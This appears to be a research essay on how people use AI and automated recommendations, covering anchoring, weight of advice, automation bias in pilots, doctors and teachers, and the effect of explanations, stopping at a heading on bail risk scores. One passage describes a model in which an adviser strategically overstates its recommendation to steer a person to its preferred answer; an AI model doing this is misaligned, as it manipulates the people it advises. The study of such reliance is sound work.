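A default takes effect when a person does nothing, but a recommended value can also influence someone who reads the file, thinks about it and enters her own figure. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office is setting the size of a hardship grant, and the software shows £800 before she has worked anything out. She would have awarded £1,000 on her own, but after seeing the £800 she awards £900. She made the final decision, and she may well think the figure came entirely from her own reading of the file.

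Moving towards £800 is not necessarily a mistake, since the software may have detected something she missed. To judge whether people use a recommendation well, we need to know roughly how much weight it deserved, as well as how far they moved.

### Anchoring and the explanations for it

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Participants should have ignored the number, since it had no bearing on the answer.

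Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too early. They gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another group the same product in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. Later work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suggested that people stop at the first value that seems plausible.

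If adjusting away from a recommended value takes effort, people in a hurry should adjust less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. In an experiment on predicting student performance, time limits made it harder for people to move away from the AI's prediction, but in a study of consumer prices, time pressure made no significant difference.

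Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether the grant should be more or less than £800, the caseworker first considers whether £800 could be right. This reminds her of facts that support a low grant, and she still has them in mind when she picks her own figure. On this account, extra time doesn't help unless she uses it to look for reasons against £800.

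People may also treat the anchor as information. A participant might reasonably assume that a researcher had a reason for mentioning a number. This can't easily explain why a number from a wheel that participants watched spin affects their estimates, but it fits AI recommendations well, because developers build the software to be informative. It also implies that a recommendation should influence people less once they learn that the software is unreliable.

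### Random numbers in sentencing, and how well anchoring replicates

The best-known test with professionals is a set of three experiments that Englich, Mussweiler and Strack published in 2006. German legal professionals read about a fictional criminal case and chose a sentence after seeing a number that should not have affected it. In one experiment the number came from an irrelevant source, and in another the participants knew that the prosecutor's demand was random.

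In the third experiment, participants themselves threw dice that the researchers had loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. They said whether a shoplifter's sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then gave their own sentence. Those who threw a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave about eight. The difference between the sentences was a little under half the six-month difference between the anchors.

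Experience did not prevent the number from influencing participants. A high number also made incriminating arguments come to mind more readily, as the selective recall explanation predicts. But the samples were small and the defendant was fictional. A real judge hears both sides argue and often has a sentencing range, which could weaken the effect of an irrelevant number.

The classic anchoring experiments have held up well when other researchers repeated them. In 2014, the Many Labs project tested four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, on more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. The effects appeared again and were larger than in the original study. Results are much weaker for numbers that merely happen to be nearby. An earlier paper reported that people would spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks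 and colleagues found little sign of such effects when they repeated this kind of experiment in 2020.

A person reviewing an AI recommendation has to compare her own judgment with the recommended value, so her situation resembles the experiments that replicated. She also usually knows far more about the case than Many Labs participants knew about Everest, which should make the anchoring effect smaller.

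### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose that a person and an AI estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The person's typical error, measured as a standard deviation, is 10, and the AI's is 5. If the person gives the AI a weight of w, then:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

variance of the error = (1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 5²

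The variance is smallest when

w = (1/5²) / (1/5² + 1/10²) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

An estimate's precision is 1/variance, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is its precision divided by the sum of the AI's and the person's precisions. The table shows the typical error for different weights. The last column assumes that the AI's estimates are also 10 too high on average and that the person doesn't know this.

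| Weight on the AI | Typical error with an unbiased AI | Typical error with an AI that runs 10 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

A person who gives an unbiased AI a weight of 0.4 underuses good advice, cutting her error from 10 to 6.3 when she could have cut it to 4.5. If the AI is biased by 10, the same weight shifts her answers by 4. Over hundreds of cases, her own errors roughly cancel out because they go in both directions, but the shift of 4 remains.

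With the biased AI, the best weight falls to about 0.44, so her 0.4 is almost ideal. The same weight can be too cautious with one system and about right with another, so you can't judge from the weight of advice alone whether someone uses advice well.

The formula also assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated. A person and an AI that work from the same incomplete file tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI in this example rises to 1, because the person's estimate adds nothing to the AI's.

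People anchor on a number when they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. A number from loaded dice carries no information about the right answer, so any weight on it is too much. An AI estimate deserves some weight, so only the excess is an error. Many studies measure how far people move towards the AI's estimate and count all of the movement as anchoring, without separating out sensible use of advice.

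### Two AI portfolios and 400 pension savers

Some decisions have no correct answer to compare with, and what matters is how much the choice of system changes the outcome. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied such a decision with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions leave the investment choices to them. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risks. Participants then saw an AI's portfolio beside their own and could revise theirs. Their bonus, from 500 to 30,000 won, depended on how the chosen portfolio did in a simulation.

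In spring 2024, the researchers had given the same product table to two OpenAI models, asking each 100 times and using its most common answer. That answer came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 30% into one of the two riskiest products and 20% into another high-risk product. GPT-4o's put 20% into each of the two safest products and spread the rest over eight others. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios, chosen at random, and knew only that it came from an AI.

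To measure pass-through, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. If A is the aggressive portfolio, C the conservative one and p a participant's portfolio, each written as a list of eleven percentages, then:

position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The conservative recommendation scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1, and a portfolio halfway between them scores 0.5. After adjusting for participants' starting portfolios, those who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.368 higher on this line than those who saw the conservative one. Pass-through was therefore about 37%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. The difference showed up in most features of the portfolios:

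| Feature (aggressive minus conservative) | Difference between the recommendations | Difference between final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return, percentage points | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Volatility, percentage points | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Share in high-risk products, percentage points | 40 | 13.7 |
| Share in low-risk products, percentage points | −20 | −7.7 |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 |
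| Sharpe ratio | −0.071 | 0.012 (could be chance) |

The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe product, divided by volatility, so it measures the extra return an investor gets for the risk taken. The recommendations changed how much risk people took without detectably improving this ratio. The ranking of the two portfolios on this ratio also depends on the researchers' assumption that the products' returns are uncorrelated, and it reverses if they are modestly correlated. Neither portfolio was clearly better, yet the choice of model moved people's investments by more than a third of the difference between the two.

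Most participants responded to the advice, but few results suggest that they simply accepted it. Of the 400, 323 (81%) revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, the revisers moved about half of the way to it. Including those who changed nothing, the average weight of advice was 0.41. Revisers also made changes that the AI had not suggested, which accounted for nearly half of the revision by the researchers' measure.

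A random half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. People who were wrong about this revised as much as the others did, but less of their revision moved toward the AI's portfolio. The researchers asked about this after the decision, so some participants may have adopted the belief to justify ignoring the advice.

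The effect on pension savers was far larger than in the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, where a higher AI score barely changed an applicant's chances. The admissions officers had each applicant's full file and professional criteria, and their software gave a score without recommending a decision. The pension savers faced a question with no right answer and saw a complete solution. These differences may explain the gap, though no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

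The pension experiment covers a single hypothetical decision with a small bonus at stake. Participants also chose a portfolio before they saw the AI's, which may have made them stick with their own. Even so, the results suggest that a pension provider's choice among these models would affect how much risk its customers took, although each customer would have the final say.

### How much weight people give to AI estimates

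Earlier research asked instead whether people trust algorithms more or less than they trust other people. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported algorithm aversion, meaning that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it forecast better than a human. In 2018, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation, meaning that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

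The 2018 study found that people were more willing to rely on the output when they could change it. However, we can't infer from a preference for one adviser over another how far a recommendation moves people's estimates. More recent studies measure this directly.

Rosbach and colleagues worked with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. In each round, they judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

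reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

Reliance averaged 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). More experienced experts relied on the AI less, by 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale. With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

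The reliance measure ignores the direction of movement. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and two weeks later the expert says 30%. She has moved away from the AI, but the formula still gives a reliance of 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Ordinary inconsistency between two sittings therefore counts as reliance. A regression that accounts for direction gave similar results, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

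If an expert and the AI were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, the best weight to put on the AI's estimate would be exactly 0.5. So the weight experts put on the AI is not necessarily an anchoring effect, though Rosbach and colleagues interpret it as one. Better evidence of anchoring is that on images where the AI's estimate was poor, the experts gave it less weight but still moved towards it.

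In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied how people respond when two AI systems give them different advice. In their online game, 69 people on a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from a city's own AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal assistant in their final forecasts.

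With a single adviser, the estimated weight of advice depended heavily on how it was calculated. A fit to all forecasts together gave 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for the human expert. Averaging the weights calculated for each participant reversed the order, with 0.38 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. The joint fit is more sensitive to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast, so participants may have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice in those cases. Small differences between published weights of advice therefore don't mean much unless the researchers calculated them in the same way.

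Giving advice only partial weight also limits an adviser's influence less than it appears to. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, an adviser who knows the weights can overstate the recommendation to get the result it wants. Suppose a person's own estimate is 50 and she gives advice a weight of 0.4. An adviser who wants her to answer 60 can recommend 75, because 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60. Her answer would be closer to her own estimate than to the recommendation, even though it was the answer the adviser wanted.

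The model assumes that people treat the advice as honest and keep their weights fixed. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version. Without telling participants, they made the city's AI err by the same amount as the personal assistant, but in the opposite direction. The average error in the final forecasts was 24.9, compared with 30.3 without this adjustment. The difference could be due to chance, as its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5.

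The weight a person gives to advice is sensible only if it changes with the quality of the advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) in which people combined their own forecast with an algorithm's, but the weight they used depended only weakly on which forecast was more informative.

### Stronger reactions to contradiction than to doubt

Many AI systems give a verdict without a number, so people must decide how far it should change their minds. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 US residents to look at 160 photographs of faces and state the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

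Participants hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with a belief they already held strongly. When they put the probability of "Over 21" at 90% or more and the AI said "Over 21", the average change was less than one percentage point. Estimates changed most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Participants who started at 10% or less moved from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI said "Over 21". Those who started close to 50%, on the opposite side from the AI, moved only about eight points.

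This is nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, prescribes for independent evidence. The AI said "Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. A belief of 2.5% should then rise to about 7%, and one of 45% to about 69%. Participants moved too far when they had been sure and not far enough when unsure.

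However, a participant who says 2.5% may be wrong much more often than that, in which case a large revision after a contradiction could be a sensible response to overconfidence. The small revisions by people who had no firm opinion are harder to defend, because these people had the most to gain from the AI.

The AI was correct for 76.3% of the photographs. Participants were correct for 61.8% before the advice and 66.2% after it, less than a third of the improvement they would have made by always following the AI. Half of them were told how accurate the AI was overall and for each age group, but they responded to its advice in much the same way as the other half. If the participants had mainly been unsure how reliable the AI was, this information should have changed their behaviour more.

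Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described how people updated their beliefs better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. Under this rule, a person moves part of the way from their own estimate toward the nearest belief that would agree with the AI's verdict, which is 50% in this task. This resembles adjustment that stops too early, except that the starting point is the person's own first answer. A caseworker who sees "refuse" when she opens a file has no first answer, so the recommendation may become her starting point.

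### Less effort when the AI is confident

People can underuse an AI's prediction and still put less effort into their own judgment because of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports both effects in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements as true or false and earned a small payment for each correct answer. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI could not.

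Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They added information when the AI put the probability at 50%, getting 62% of those cases right. But they would have done better by copying the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's prediction about the right weight but treated their own information as more reliable than it was. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

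Participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance, and they searched for information less often. Some of this is reasonable, since checking a statement is less useful when the answer is nearly certain. The researchers estimate that the lost effort only slightly reduced the quality of participants' own information. Even allowing for that loss, showing the AI's prediction was better than hiding it.

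The researchers used these results to work out which cases people should handle. They predicted 75.1% accuracy if the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest while seeing its prediction. Hiding the prediction would lower accuracy only to 74.8%, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases. A second experiment with new participants confirmed that the two arrangements performed about equally well.

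People have less to add when the model is better. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI. This estimate applies to short factual statements, where both the person and the AI can look up the answer. A caseworker, by contrast, may have a rent receipt that the software has never seen, and whether she uses it depends partly on how closely she reads the file when the recommendation looks certain.

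## When the recommendation is wrong

The final say matters most when the system is wrong, because nobody else will stop the mistake before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker's software might recommend refusal because a rent receipt is missing, when the receipt arrived in that morning's post. She will get the case right only if she suspects a mistake, checks the post, and rejects the recommendation.

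Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. The caseworker makes one if she accepts the recommendation without opening the post, or if she reads the receipt and accepts anyway, perhaps because she assumes the software has applied a rule she doesn't know. An omission error is missing a problem the system did not flag, such as the forged signature, or letting a coding agent run a destructive command because no warning appeared.

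People make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem. They make commission errors later, when they don't check a recommendation or don't act on their doubts about it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, where people never consult easily available evidence, from strong automation bias, where they know the evidence and follow the system anyway. They liken weak bias to negligence and find strong bias more worrying, because the person has the means to judge but still treats the system as the higher authority.

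Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors as automation bias when people had no real chance to check. One of their examples is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to draw up lists of potential targets in Gaza. There is evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. If the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias.

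### Pilots and the wrong engine

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) simulated an engine shutdown and compared crews who used a traditional paper checklist with crews who used one of two electronic ones. One of the electronic checklists sensed the state of the aircraft automatically, so crews could read it from the checklist instead of the instruments. This automated checklist pointed to the wrong engine, contradicting the cockpit instruments. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that 75% of crews with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one.

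The study therefore compared two kinds of checklist, not pilots with and without help. A quarter went wrong even with the paper checklist, so the automated one accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews working from memory with crews working from the checklist. They concluded that both memorised steps and checklists that report the system's state discourage crews from gathering information. On that account, any procedure that lets people act without gathering information is a danger, whether or not it involves software.

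Pilots may not know that they behave like this. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes another experiment, in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message on the cockpit's alert display. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. An agency that asks its staff whether they check the software's recommendations may likewise get sincere but unreliable answers.

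### What an imperfect aid adds and what it costs

An experiment by Linda Skitka's group makes it possible to compare how much the same aid helped and harmed its users. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes 80 students who flew simulated missions in which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, called for a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

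| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six.

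On average, the students did better with the aid, though it led them into errors they would hardly ever have made alone. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. Each event on which it was right gained about 0.127 correct responses, and each event on which it was wrong lost about 0.516. If e is the share of events on which it is wrong, then:

net effect per event = (1 − e) × 0.127 − e × 0.516

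This reaches zero when e is about 0.2, so if students relied on a worse aid just as much, it would stop helping them once it failed on about one event in five. They might well rely on it less, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. But general scepticism did not stop students from following most of the aid's wrong instructions. On average, they believed it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

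In a further experiment, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students working alone, although both members of each pair had to monitor the instruments. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no detectable difference. Only explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced commission errors.

These results don't show whether the students never looked at the gauges or looked and trusted the aid more. Skitka's group tested this by asking 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, in which the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar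 scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01.

Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check. In the scenarios, however, checking took no effort, since the students read both indications and their reliability on the page. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes follow a system they have reason to doubt. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that operators had acted on the automated threat classification even though they had seen that some displays were wrong.

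### Doctors and planted errors

To measure how often professionals catch errors, researchers have to know when the advice is wrong, so many of them plant the errors themselves. Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

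| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

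The drop of around 60 points for inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Without AI, these radiologists would presumably have scored somewhere between the two results. The setting was also unusual, because the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct and 30% of the later ones were wrong.

Language models have since replaced simulated ratings in such experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the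 other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

The physicians' reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained errors, so these averages understate the effect on those cases. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, and all six were about equally hard, physicians got about 62% of the flawed cases right. The planted errors misled many physicians, but most diagnoses on those cases were still correct. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers must have come from people who never saw the error.

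This trial also compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. A study of 223 healthcare professionals did measure unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI support in that study made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

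Planted errors may be more frequent and more persuasive than those of a real system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI assistance. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 (0.2% of all observations) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. These low rates are reassuring about the tool but less so about the pathologists' ability to catch its errors, because they are percentages of all observations, not just those where the AI was wrong. If the AI had erred in 2% of observations, for example, a harm rate of 0.2% would mean that one in ten of its errors had led to harm.

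Evidence from routine care suggests the same, with a similar limit. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the clinical notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who didn't, and it performed close to chance. Physicians therefore probably didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The result can't show what they did in the few cases where an assessment was wrong, since a handful of copied mistakes would hardly change the notes overall.

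### Harsh marks and lenient marks

All these experiments compare advice of different quality, so they don't show whether it mattered that the advice came from an AI. A wrong suggestion from a colleague can also mislead people, as the research on anchoring would predict. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the source. They gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and asked them to revise the score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was attributed to a fellow teacher or an AI system. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers from Greece took part.

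When the score was too harsh, the gap between the teacher's revised mark and an objective rating of the work was 22% larger under the AI label. The label made no statistically detectable difference when the score was too lenient.

The 22% is the relative difference in error between two groups of teachers who both started from a wrong score. If teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work ended up 10 points away from the objective rating, those who saw the AI label would have ended up 12.2 points away. The harsh score had probably already caused an error, and the AI label added to it.

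Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to beliefs about the AI. Teachers who saw a harsh AI score thought the system was more capable and more responsible for the mark. Megalokonomou interprets this as people taking strictness as a sign of competence and not extending the same trust to leniency. The role of beliefs is less certain than the 22% figure, because the researchers randomised the labels but could only measure the beliefs. It is consistent with the finding that students in Skitka's study made more errors if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility.

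If the pattern holds outside schools, human review would correct an AI's errors unevenly. A wrong refusal of housing support resembles a harsh mark, and it harms the applicant. Reviewers would then be weakest at catching the errors that hurt applicants most. No one has shown this for benefits decisions, where a caseworker may also see approval as the riskier choice for her office.

Monash Business School also reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who described themselves as confident with technology. Younger teachers have usually marked less work, so their result fits the mammography study, in which inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often. The results for the other two groups suggest that education and familiarity with technology don't make up for a lack of experience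 with the task. Even that experience doesn't always help, since a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Overriding the algorithm, but not for everyone

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with between 605 and 1,345 participants. The experiments found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert when other evidence contradicted it. Participants overrode the algorithm in those cases.

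The Greek teachers and the Dutch participants may have produced different results because their tasks differed. A teacher has to mark the work herself to discover that a score is too harsh. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed their participants the contradicting evidence, as Skitka did in her imagined cockpit scenario, where the preference for the computer also disappeared. Human review seems to work much better when the evidence is already in front of the reviewer than when she has to produce it.

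However, participants in one of the Dutch experiments were more willing to follow advice when it matched an ethnic stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the cause was their own prejudice, which the advice gave them a reason to act on.

Selective adherence can make a biased process look careful. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 40 applicants, 20 from an ethnic minority and 20 from the majority. A caseworker overrides the recommendation for 15 of the majority applicants but only eight of the minority applicants.

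| | Minority applicants | Majority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals recommended | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals she overrides | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong refusals that take effect | 12 | 5 |

The reviewer catches 23 of the software's 40 errors, so she is not simply accepting whatever it recommends. The software treats both groups alike, but after her review more than twice as many minority applicants as majority applicants lose support they were entitled to. An office would see this only if it broke down its overrides by group and knew which recommendations were wrong.

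The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. This is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence comes from members of the public, and it is still uncertain how officials behave in ordinary times.

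### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Developers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that users can spot bad reasoning, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Explanations had no clear effect on how far the AI's recommended portfolio changed the choices of the pension savers in the last section, but neither recommendation there was clearly wrong.

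Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied people who give up a correct answer for a wrong one. In an online experiment, 200 participants classified prices with the help of an AI, and some of them also saw which features of the item had influenced the AI's output. These explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced how often participants adopted a wrong recommendation. But this perceived transparency also made participants trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these led them to adopt wrong recommendations more often.

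Opposing effects can cancel out, which may be one reason other experiments find that explanations change little. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern when the AI's recommendation was right. Their account of the mechanism relies on statistical associations between participants' reported trust and their decisions, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of error rates. An earlier randomised study of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), had a clearer result. Systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

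A citation is a different kind of explanation, because the user can read the source and judge whether it supports the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and attaches its sources to each answer. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians answered, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

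The most informative cases are those in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both:

| Physician's view of the sources | CORA right, physician wrong at first | Physician adopted the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

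Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they thought that no source supported it, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought that at least one did. The physicians who gave up their answer had looked at the evidence and judged that it supported the system. This is closer to being misled by evidence that the system selected than to automation bias in the usual sense of following a system against the available evidence.

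The physicians' reaction to supporting sources was nevertheless reasonable. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where a source seemed to support it, so physicians who always switched in these cases would have got 121 right instead of 101. Even where no source seemed to support it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases, and the physicians were right in 40. Across all 219 disagreements, the physicians lost 61 correct answers by keeping their own view when CORA was right and 17 by giving it up when CORA was wrong.

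Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a correct answer as the more dangerous kind of error. For the patient, a wrong diagnosis is equally bad however the physician reached it, and by that standard these physicians relied on CORA too little. The difference still matters to a hospital, because an error that the system introduces can recur with every physician who sees the same answer, while physicians' own mistakes vary.

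The split by citation rests on only 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. The experiment also didn't randomize whether the sources seemed supportive. The researchers reminded the physicians to judge the sources separately from whether CORA was correct, but a physician already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously. And because everyone saw citations, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors without them.

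An explanation that people can check against an independent source is more useful than one that merely makes the system look competent, but checking it won't always reveal that the recommendation is wrong. The caseworker could look up the regulation that the software cites for recommending refusal and find that it does require a rent receipt. The explanation would be accurate, but the recommendation would still be wrong because the receipt is in the post.

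## Judges and risk scores

The caseworker can discover that the software is wrong by opening the post, but a judge setting bail has no such check. The judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, and the outcome can be observed only for defendants who are released. People can therefore see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have come to court.

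Bail decisions are still one of the best settings for studying how professionals use algorithms. American courts have used risk scores for many years and keep records of their decisions. Some courts changed their rules on a known date, and others assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers can make comparisons that are impossible in most workplaces.

### How Kentucky scored defendants

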